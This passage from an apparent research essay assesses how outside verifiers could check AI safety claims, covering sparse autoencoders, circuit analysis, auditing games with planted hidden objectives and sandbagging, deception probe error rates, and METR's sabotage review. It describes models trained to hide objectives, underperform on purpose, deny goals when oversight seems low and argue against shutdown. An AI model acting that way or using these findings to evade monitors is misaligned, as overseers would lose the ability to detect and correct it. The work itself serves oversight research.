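This is fairly reassuring for a feature that is often active, as one for refusal might be. It is less reassuring for absence claims. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance on ordinary text, where a feature for a rarely triggered hidden objective would contribute almost nothing. If a feature appears in a fraction q of training runs, the chance that k independent runs all miss it is

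(1 − q)ᵏ

If q, the chance that a run finds the feature, is 75%, two runs will both miss it only about 6% of the time. If q is 5%, a verifier would need 45 runs for a 90% chance of finding it. Checking that an autoencoder performs well doesn't solve the problem, because good performance doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, 2026).

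In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers published negative results for sparse autoencoders and gave research on them lower priority. Seth and Sankarapu cite this work among several studies in which autoencoders did worse than linear probes, or no better than random baselines, on practical tasks. A verifier who receives an autoencoder result about refusal should therefore also train an ordinary probe, which takes little compute. If the probe predicts refusals better, the developer needs a good reason for relying on the autoencoder.

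### Convincing results from random networks

A method that finds meaningful features in a trained model should find far fewer in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, trained autoencoders on the activations, and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. They then tested whether a language model could use a description to tell where in a text the feature was active.

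In many settings, descriptions for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The scores were closer for the larger models than for the smallest. A control in which each word's starting vector was fresh noise scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that ordinary text already has a sparse structure, which even a random network may preserve. A feature that reliably activates on "anthrax" may show only that the word is in the prompt.

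One difference was that features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while most of those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. A verifier can therefore test the developer's "dangerous request" feature on dangerous requests that avoid the obvious words.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders with a part fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making precise edits to the model's behaviour. The usual scores therefore can't establish that autoencoder features are meaningful, though the result doesn't show that they are meaningless,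 because the rest of each partly random autoencoder was still trained.

A test on artificial data supports the same conclusion. The researchers built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. If real models are similar, an autoencoder will be worst at finding the rare features that an absence claim is about.

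### More than one explanation fits

Some developers may claim to know how their model decides to refuse. Such claims often describe a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself. A developer might say that one group of components detects a dangerous request and another triggers the refusal.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether standard tests would single out one such explanation. It uses a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check exhaustively. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and both give the same answers.

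The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid interpretations as simple logic gates. They also searched the network for matches to two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict one another. In experiments on other small networks, larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer.

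Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but they want anyone who thinks the problem goes away at scale to show it. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour. Whether a verifier needs a unique explanation depends on the claim. The claim "Suppressing this direction stops refusals" can be true even if suppressing other directions does the same, but "The model can only be made to comply by disabling this circuit" is false if disabling a different circuit also makes it comply.

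Later work on a real, though old, language model suggests that the analyst's choices matter a great deal. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 small performs a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices in the analysis, including how to switch components off and how to measure the result, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale's software turned each circuit into a short statement of the sort a company might put in its technical documentation under the EU's AI Act.

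Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. When all analyses used the same measure of success, disagreement fell to 59.4%. The results also depend on the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which proposes stability guarantees for circuits, notes that equivalent examples of the same concept can yield substantially different circuits.

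Mahale proposes that a company should file such evidence only if the most common statement accounts for a large enough share of all defensible analyses. With a tolerance of 20%, that share must be at least 80%. In this study it was 41%. The study covers one model and one task, and just over half of the analyses that produced circuits used the same one of the four measures of success. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size. Still, if a developer reports one circuit for refusal, a verifier should rerun the search with a few other reasonable settings before accepting it.

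### When a description is false

Natural language autoencoders bring a different problem, because their output can be plainly false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and tested it by running the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on passages of ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check its claims against each passage. General themes were right more often than specifics. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular source that the text did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, quotes Anthropic's figures, in which 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

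Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also damaged the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. If the verbalizer's description for a refused request is that the model has noticed a dangerous question about ricin, a verifier should trust the general claim, "dangerous question", more than the specific one, "ricin", and should trust both more if they recur.

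These tests cover only claims about the text, which a judge can check against the text itself. Claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked this way, so Anthropic's researchers used other methods. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

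In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Attribution graphs, which trace the effects of autoencoder features on an output, supported this. The researchers also edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", turned the edited text back into an activation and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. A verifier could ask for this kind of check before relying on a description, though it takes much longer than reading the description.

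The MATS team could test the method because Anthropic had released its code. They trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth of Anthropic's data, and it explained 70% of the variance in the model's activations, close to Anthropic's 75%. In the first stage of training, the verbalizer learns from descriptions written by Claude. The team repeated the training but asked Claude for false descriptions. The resulting autoencoder still explained 68% of the variance, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

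Both plausibility figures are far below those for Opus 4.6, so the experiment may be weak evidence about larger models. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps the reconstruction a lot and may partly explain the result. But the result supports the earlier objection that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true.

### A pilot protocol for one refusal claim

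In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu of the company Lexsi Labs proposed a procedure with six elements for checking claims like the one about biological weapons. It has no results yet.

The claim has to take the form "the model reliably does X in context C", and the verifier must be able to judge whether the model did X on prompts the verifier chose. For example, "the model reliably refuses requests for detailed help with making a biological weapon, in English, with the system prompt used in the product" qualifies once the parties agree on what "reliably" means. "The model is safe" does not, because it specifies neither a behavior nor a context. If the verifier tries 1,000 such requests and the model refuses them all, the failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.3%.

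The developer then supplies three lines of evidence besides ordinary refusal rates. The first is a linear probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal. The second is an activation-patching result that identifies components without which refusals fall below a set level. The third compares the model before and after safety training to show that the probe direction or the circuit emerged during that training.

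An outside body sets minimum thresholds before anyone runs the tests, and the developer and verifier may agree to make them stricter but not looser. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new prompts. Removing the components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations, and the before-and-after difference must be greater than zero.

An AUROC of 0.95 may not be enough for a probe that has to work in practice. If the scores of dangerous and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will catch only half of the dangerous ones. Seth and Sankarapu took this minimum from a study whose deception probes scored 0.96 to 0.999, so there is no reason to expect it to suit refusal. The result also depends heavily on the choice of new prompts, as the lie detectors' poor scores on unfamiliar kinds of lies showed.

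The other two floors look weak. Suppose the model refuses 97% of requests. Across random batches of 100 requests, the refusal rate varies with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, so a drop of 2.6 points would pass. With batches of 25, the floor would rise to 5.1 points. The verifier would therefore have to fix the batch size in advance, and even then a model that still refused 90% of requests could pass. The before-and-after test has no margin for noise. If safety training had changed nothing, random variation would give a positive difference about half the time.

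The verifier uses the developer's published code to reproduce each line of evidence in a secure enclave, and logs any deviation. Seth and Sankarapu think this is feasible now for probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters as aspirational. They also consider the before-and-after comparison aspirational, because it requires the model as it was before safety training, which developers may be unwilling to share.

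The parties also fix a computing budget in advance, for example one day on an H100 chip. This stops the developer from inflating the computing the check requires, and stops the verifier from searching until something fails. Ignoring the enclave's overhead, one H100 could run about 250 million tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model in a day. Switching off 5,000 components one at a time on 100 prompts of 200 tokens each would take 100 million tokens. The budget would not cover training a new sparse autoencoder, since running the model for one took about four days in the earlier estimate.

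Finally, the verifier publishes a report whatever the outcome, with a verdict of reproduced, partially reproduced or not reproduced. Suppose the probe reaches 0.97 and removing the components cuts refusals by 40 points, but the probe worked just as well before safety training. The verdict would be "partially reproduced", which might be unfair to the developer. A model can learn to recognise dangerous requests from ordinary text and only later learn to refuse them, so the probe's success before safety training would be weak evidence against the claim that the model refuses reliably.

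### A repeatable probe can still be wrong

The strongest objection to their proposal, according to Seth and Sankarapu, is that a probe can give the same result every time without detecting what matters for safety. The refusal probe might detect alarming vocabulary, while something else in the model determines whether it refuses. Standardising such evidence would replace fragile claims about behaviour with fragile claims about internals, which may look more scientific than they are. A developer could even train its model to have an internal signal that passes the test but plays no part in refusals during real use.

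They reply that no line of evidence is decisive by itself. The probe shows that the information is present, patching shows what affects refusals, and the before-and-after comparison shows when the mechanism appeared. It is harder to get all three wrong, or to fake all three, than just one. They also want verifiers to test the evidence adversarially and report their uncertainty, so that nobody takes a reproduced probe result to mean that the model has the property.

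Agreement among several lines of evidence strengthens the developer's claim only if each line can fail separately. If the developer's dangerous prompts all contain alarming words and its harmless ones do not, the probe will learn to detect the words, patching between the two sets may find the components that process them, and safety training may have strengthened the model's reaction to them. All three lines would then support the same wrong explanation. The verifier can expose this with its own prompts if they include dangerous requests in innocent language and harmless requests full of alarming words.

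A verifier who follows the developer's code also keeps the developer's analytic choices. Given Mahale's results, that seems too generous, particularly for the patching evidence. Reserving part of the computing budget for settings or methods the verifier chooses would be a modest change, and would bring the pilot closer to reaching the conclusion in a different way.

If pilots cannot make internal evidence reproducible enough, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate. For biological weapons, the developer could then claim only a refusal rate on a stated kind of request, which a verifier can check without looking inside the model.

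## Testing the methods on models with known hidden faults

Suppose a developer searches its model for hidden objectives and finds none, and a verifier repeats the search with the same result. How reassuring this is depends on how often such a search finds a hidden objective when there is one, and nobody can measure that on a model whose objectives are unknown.

Researchers evaluate interpretability methods with a blind test, often called an auditing game. A red team trains a model to have a hidden property, such as a secret goal. A blue team, which doesn't know what the property is, investigates the model and submits an answer. Because the red team planted the fault, it knows whether the answer is right.

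Blind tests can measure two rates. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty models in which the blue team finds the fault. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound models that the team calls faulty. Measuring f requires sound models, and several of the best-known tests include none.

### What the two rates do to a clean result

Let p be the probability of a hidden fault before the search. After a clean result, the probability is

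p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, p is 5%. A search that detects 75% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will clear, on average, 12.5 faulty models and 855 sound ones, so about 1.4% of the cleared models are faulty. If the search detects only 30% of faulty models, it clears 35 of them and the share rises to 3.9%, so a clean result only slightly lowers the verifier's initial estimate of 5%.

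The better search flags 37.5 faulty models and 95 sound ones, so an alarm raises the probability of a fault to only 28%. That is enough to justify a closer look at the model, but not to conclude that it is faulty.

It takes many test models to establish a high detection rate. If a team finds n faults out of n, the lowest detection rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/n)

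If a team finds 10 out of 10 hidden faults, the result supports a detection rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 90%, the team has to find 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if it misses one. A team that raises no false alarms on ten sound models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Most published blind tests are too small to support precise rates, or they measure only detection or only false alarms.

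### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the best-known blind test of this kind. They trained a model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The biases included favouring recipes with chocolate and disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, a blue team had to discover that the model was acting this way to please the reward model.

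*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts a game with four teams. The three that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite the game in support of internal evidence. But the fourth team had neither the internals nor the training data, so we can't tell from its failure which of them mattered.

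Later work suggests that the sparse autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a 2025 version of the game in which an AI agent replaced the human teams. The agent could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agent search for incriminating text. That would be little help in finding a real hidden objective, which might not be described in any document.

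In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a harder version of the game. They trained their natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. With no training data to search, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and under 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any version.

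The newer method is a real improvement, but its detection rate is still low. Running the auditor many times could help. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 13% of the time, ten attempts would find the motive at least once in 75% of cases. But they would also give the auditor ten chances to invent a motive. The game can't measure how often that would happen, because the auditor was told to explain the model's misalignment and never had to judge a sound model.

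### The UK test on deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute's test, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included sound models. The red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. Cedar did badly on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Both performed better when the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that they were capable of doing so.

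The other three models were sound but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was an ordinary small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look larger.

The blue team of three or four people received the weights, the test results and a trusted small model for comparison. It did not know which models were faulty, how the red team had trained them or which models they came from. It had 160 person-hours for the first phase. It could read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, but could not train the models or use gradients.

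It judged only one of the five models, Oak, correctly, while calling every model sound would have been right for three. It put the probability of underperformance above 90% for all three sound models and at 25% for Cedar, which was faulty, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The second phase added 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The blue team trained models on a single correct answer and looked for a sudden improvement. This exposed Cedar and made the team less suspicious of Maple. But the team ran out of time to try the technique on hacking exercises, so it withdrew its correct verdict on Oak. The team's final score was two out of five. Later analysis showed that the technique would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

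The probes had been right about Cedar, giving it high deception scores across many tasks. Relying on these scores would have somewhat improved the first-phase predictions, but the blue team did not trust them, partly because the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also triggered the probes. A verifier assessing whether a developer's method works should therefore test the people using the tool as well as the tool itself, because they may dismiss a correct result.

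Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate a detection rate. A team that catches one faulty model out of two could have a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The rules may also have distorted the answers, because the blue team had to give a probability of at least 90% for each faulty model to win, which rewarded overconfidence.

In an easier practice game, the sound models had no misleading habits, and the blue team wrongly flagged none of them. So the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how strangely the sound models behave, and commercial models have many unintended strange habits.

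### AuditBench and the missing sound models

AuditBench has more faulty models than the earlier games. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

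| Tools available to the agent | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| The best tool without access to internals, in which a helper model writes many text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, so these figures are generous.

Interpretability tools did worse than the best tools that used only text, though they helped with some models. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall for any training method, but there were exceptions, including a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation,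 where they raised success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent often had useful evidence but did not use it well. In one case, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, a clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. Interpretability researchers might well have done better, so the results are weaker evidence against tools used by experts than against tools used in automated audits.

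All 56 models are faulty, so AuditBench can't measure how often a method reports a fault in a model that has none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) suggests that this false-alarm rate can be very high. In one of its experiments, an AI auditor read a model's answers and had to describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. For a Llama 70B model with no planted quirk, the auditor concluded that there was none in only 49% or 53% of trials, depending on the prompt. It was most often misled by a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could describe almost any model. If an auditor never missed a fault but raised false alarms on half of the models without one, its accusation would raise the probability that a model is faulty from 5% to only 9.5%.

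### Deception probes

A deception probe scores individual replies or tasks, so researchers can measure its detection rate at any false-alarm rate they choose. In 2025, Apollo Research reported that its probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. Seth and Sankarapu cite similar figures as evidence that suitable methods exist and that verifiers lack only the access to use them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the published code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. If 5% of replies are deceptive, the chance that a reply the probe clears is deceptive rises from 0.2% at the original detection rate to 1.4% at the corrected one.

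A probe with a high AUROC can still detect poorly, which is also a problem with the pilot protocol's minimum for refusal probes. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by AI agents that use tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive tasks at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. A monitor that reads millions of messages may need a false-alarm rate well below 1%, where detection would be even lower.

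Most tests of lie detectors use models instructed to lie. Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, asked whether detectors also catch lies that come from training. They first had to establish that their models were lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, in which case a lie detector should not flag the statement. Across seven existing families of models with planted faults, they found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting what they said.

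The researchers therefore trained 13 new models that mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One type has the hidden belief that the user is female, but its answers deny any knowledge of the user's gender. To check whether this belief affected a task that did not mention it, they asked for translations into French, where a speaker's gender can change the words.

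On these models, Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, down from 0.85 on instructed lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Another model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but that comparison is unfair to the probes because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but they think detectors may still be useful as one tool among several.

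The newest results are considerably better. *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (October 2026), describes probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts. The best probes read several layers and many tokens at once. The researchers tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the study by Cooney and colleagues. The best probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for one that underperforms in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not believe, when questioned, that it underperforms. When the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

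Access to activations was not the main reason for this success. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as answers to "Did you respond truthfully?" gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. A verifier with access only to token probabilities could have done about as well on these models.

The eighth model is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a clean result. When its system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and denies doing so. It behaves normally for free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials in the enterprise setting, with 2% false alarms. When the model denied the same goal to free-tier users, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, the same rate as for honest replies.

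| Probe and setting | Detection | False alarms | Chance of deception after a clean score, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% | 1.4% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 2.3% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 4.1% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, enterprise setting | 94% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, free-tier setting | 2% | 2% | 5% |

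*AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn and detections per task, so its figures in the last column are approximate.

These rates apply to single replies or tasks, whereas an absence claim is about a whole model. Asking more questions helps if the probe's misses are independent. In the free-tier setting they are not, because the hidden goal is inactive throughout, so even a thousand questions would give uninformative scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model may, in effect, believe its denial. A lie detector can't find a fault that the model isn't lying about, so a verifier has to test many contexts, including the system prompts that the developer's customers use.

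A good result for one probe also doesn't show that another will work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the layer or the training data. Probes matched to a particular kind of deception did better than a single general one. A developer that cites published detection rates should therefore show that its own probe achieves them on its own model.

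### Are planted faults easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that the faults are artificial. A red team usually takes a finished model and trains it briefly on examples of one behaviour, which may leave unusually clear traces. A fault that arose during ordinary training might be more diffuse. If so, the detection rate for planted faults would overstate how well a method works on real ones.

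Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same harmless faults, such as a preference for Italian food, in different ways. They trained 61 small models with seven methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same fault showed it about equally often. One method mixed the fault into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They made another 96 models by training a clean model on the outputs of a faulty one.

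Detection rates depended heavily on how the models acquired the fault. An activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, identified the fault 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in those that had learned from a faulty model's outputs. For faults mixed into the original training, the rate was 10.8%. The models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact ratios may not apply to large ones. Still, if real faults were 2.5 times harder to find than planted ones, a method that detects 75% of planted faults would detect only 30% of real ones. With a 10% false alarm rate, a clean result would then lower a 5% risk to 3.9%, rather than to the 1.4% implied by 75% detection.

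Planting can also make faults harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, showed that the training often damages the model. In one published collection, the faulty models' written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. In another, the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words, revealed the fault most clearly in the models closest to the original in general ability. A tool may therefore fail on a damaged test model but work on a healthy one. Taylor and colleagues add that their red team directly trained models to underperform, so the models never had to reason in writing about doing so. Models that learned to underperform on their own might reveal more.

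So the evidence supports the objection for some common ways of planting faults, but not in general. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of model behaviour, says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

A better reply is to test on faults that no researcher planted. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on these models. All four of their probe designs separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This is good evidence that probes can detect dishonesty that arose in a developer's own training, but weaker evidence that they can find an unknown fault, because the researchers already knew which subjects to ask about.

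Planted-fault tests are useful even if the bias can't be measured. A method that misses most simple faults planted in otherwise healthy models deserves little weight in a claim that a model lacks a fault. Detecting the faults is some evidence that a method works, and stronger evidence if they were planted in several ways. But a model can be trained to evade a known detector, so a detection rate measured on models without this training may not hold for models that have had it. The red team in the UK test was not allowed to train its models to evade methods that read internals, and Cooney and colleagues didn't include such training either.

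### A secret test set

A verifier could build its own set of models with planted faults and require the developer's interpretability team to examine them before the team's clean result counts as evidence. The verifier would need to keep these models secret, because test models lose their value once they are public. Taylor, Cooney, Sheshadri and their colleagues all released theirs, so a developer can tune its tools on them, and future AI auditors may be trained on descriptions of them.

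The test models should be variants of the developer's own model. Szablewski and colleagues found that the ranking of training methods by difficulty sometimes changed when they switched base models, and they warn that a tool that works on one base model may not work on another. The verifier would therefore need to fine-tune the developer's model on the developer's servers, ideally inside a secure enclave so that the interpretability team can't see the training data. The verifier can plant a fault by training only an adapter, which takes little compute.

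Each faulty model needs a matching control without the fault, so that a team can't succeed just by detecting that a model has been fine-tuned. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for example, pairs each of five faulty models with a control trained on the same user prompts but with good answers. The faulty models, including one that argues against being shut down and one that leaves out safety warnings, misbehave only when the system prompt suggests that oversight is low.

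The verifier should also plant the same fault in several ways, including the harder ones that Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and record how often each model shows it. It should check that the models still converse and reason normally, as Wang and colleagues advise. Some of the sound models should have odd but harmless habits. Otherwise the test will understate the false-alarm rate, as the UK practice game would have done.

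Before the test starts, the verifier gives a third party a cryptographic hash of the answer key, so that it can't change the answers later. The developer's team writes down its method, its thresholds and the hours it will spend on each model. These should match what it did to support its claim about the real model, since results from a week of expert work on each test model reveal little about how well an afternoon's automated scan works. The verifier can also include an unlabelled copy of the release candidate among the test models, so that the team judges it by the same procedure and under the same conditions as the models used to measure the error rates.

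The team should give a probability of a fault for each model and describe any fault it suspects. The verifier can score the probabilities with the Brier score, the average of

(q − x)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 for a faulty model and 0 for a sound one. Lower is better, and a team gets its best expected score by stating what it really believes, so it has no reason to exaggerate as the UK blue team probably did. A separate referee should judge the descriptions, because a team that answers "faulty" for the wrong reason hasn't found the fault.

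Suppose the set has 30 faulty and 30 sound models, and the team finds 21 of the faults and raises 3 false alarms. The best estimates are 70% detection and 10% false alarms, so a clean result on the release candidate lowers a 5% risk of a fault to about 1.7%. At the pessimistic 95% confidence limits, detection is 53% and false alarms are 24%, and the risk falls only to about 3.2%. The verifier should publish both figures and the kinds of fault in the set, because the rates apply only to similar faults.

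The testing takes a lot of work, but not a prohibitive amount. The UK blue team had 32 person-hours per model in its first phase, and at that pace 60 models would take 1,920 hours, about a working year for one person. A developer that uses automated auditors could finish much sooner. The verifier also has to keep replacing models, since a team that has learned the answers can't take the same test again. It could replace them less often by publishing only total scores and revealing only a few retired models each year, which would still let outsiders judge whether the test was fair.

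## What outside reviewers have seen and been allowed to publish

Most of the checks described so far are proposals, or experiments on open-weight models. For closed frontier models, most of the public record of outside scrutiny comes from METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on what models can do autonomously, from March 2023 to September 2026, and the developer took part in 12 of them. Since 2025, METR has also reviewed developers' written arguments that their models are safe. These reviews are the closest thing yet to external verification of a safety claim, and in one of them the claim was based partly on interpretability.

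### The pilot sabotage review

In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. METR received a draft in August and reviewed it for about ten weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains what METR saw and where it disagreed.

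Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also shared sample data from its alignment assessments and the internal evidence behind its conclusion that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early Opus 4 checkpoint.

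METR did little testing of its own for this review. It had already measured the length of software tasks the models could complete. It considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of agent misbehaviour, but didn't because the monitors were meant to detect different behaviours.

For much of the rest, METR relied on an assurance checklist, in which the developer either confirms or does not confirm each assumption and gives a short explanation. For example, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability, that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose, and that METR could read its raw written reasoning. In one item about the model's internals, METR asked whether Anthropic had any particular reason to believe that the model computes enough between one written token and the next to reason about complex matters, such as whether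 to underperform on a test. An interpretability researcher could investigate this by reading activations, but METR had only the company's answer.

METR couldn't publish the answers, so it asked Anthropic to make them available to Anthropic's employees, and sought interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, and volunteers are not a random sample. Even with random selection, if one employee in five would know about a particular misstatement, METR would have an 80% chance of missing it after one interview and an 11% chance after ten.

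The checklist did expose one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the original answer to miscommunication inside the company.

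The process can therefore catch an honest error. But METR conceded when it released the review that it had to take many claims on good faith, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. For example, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although its agreement depended partly on those estimates.

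An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear. This is good evidence that Anthropic responded to criticism, but much weaker evidence about the model, since a developer can remove an issue by rewording a claim.

Only internal evidence could settle two of the three remaining significant issues. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests, or to pursue misaligned goals, without writing anything about either. Anthropic's case relied heavily on the model's behaviour in tests and its written reasoning, neither of which would reveal this. METR also thought that Anthropic overstated the value of its auditing games, including the one with the fictitious Oxford paper. It was not surprised that auditors, especially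 those with the training data, could catch such broad and easily triggered behaviour, and thought this was weak evidence that they could catch rarer or subtler faults. METR still agreed that the risk was low, largely because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

### The Opus 4.6 review

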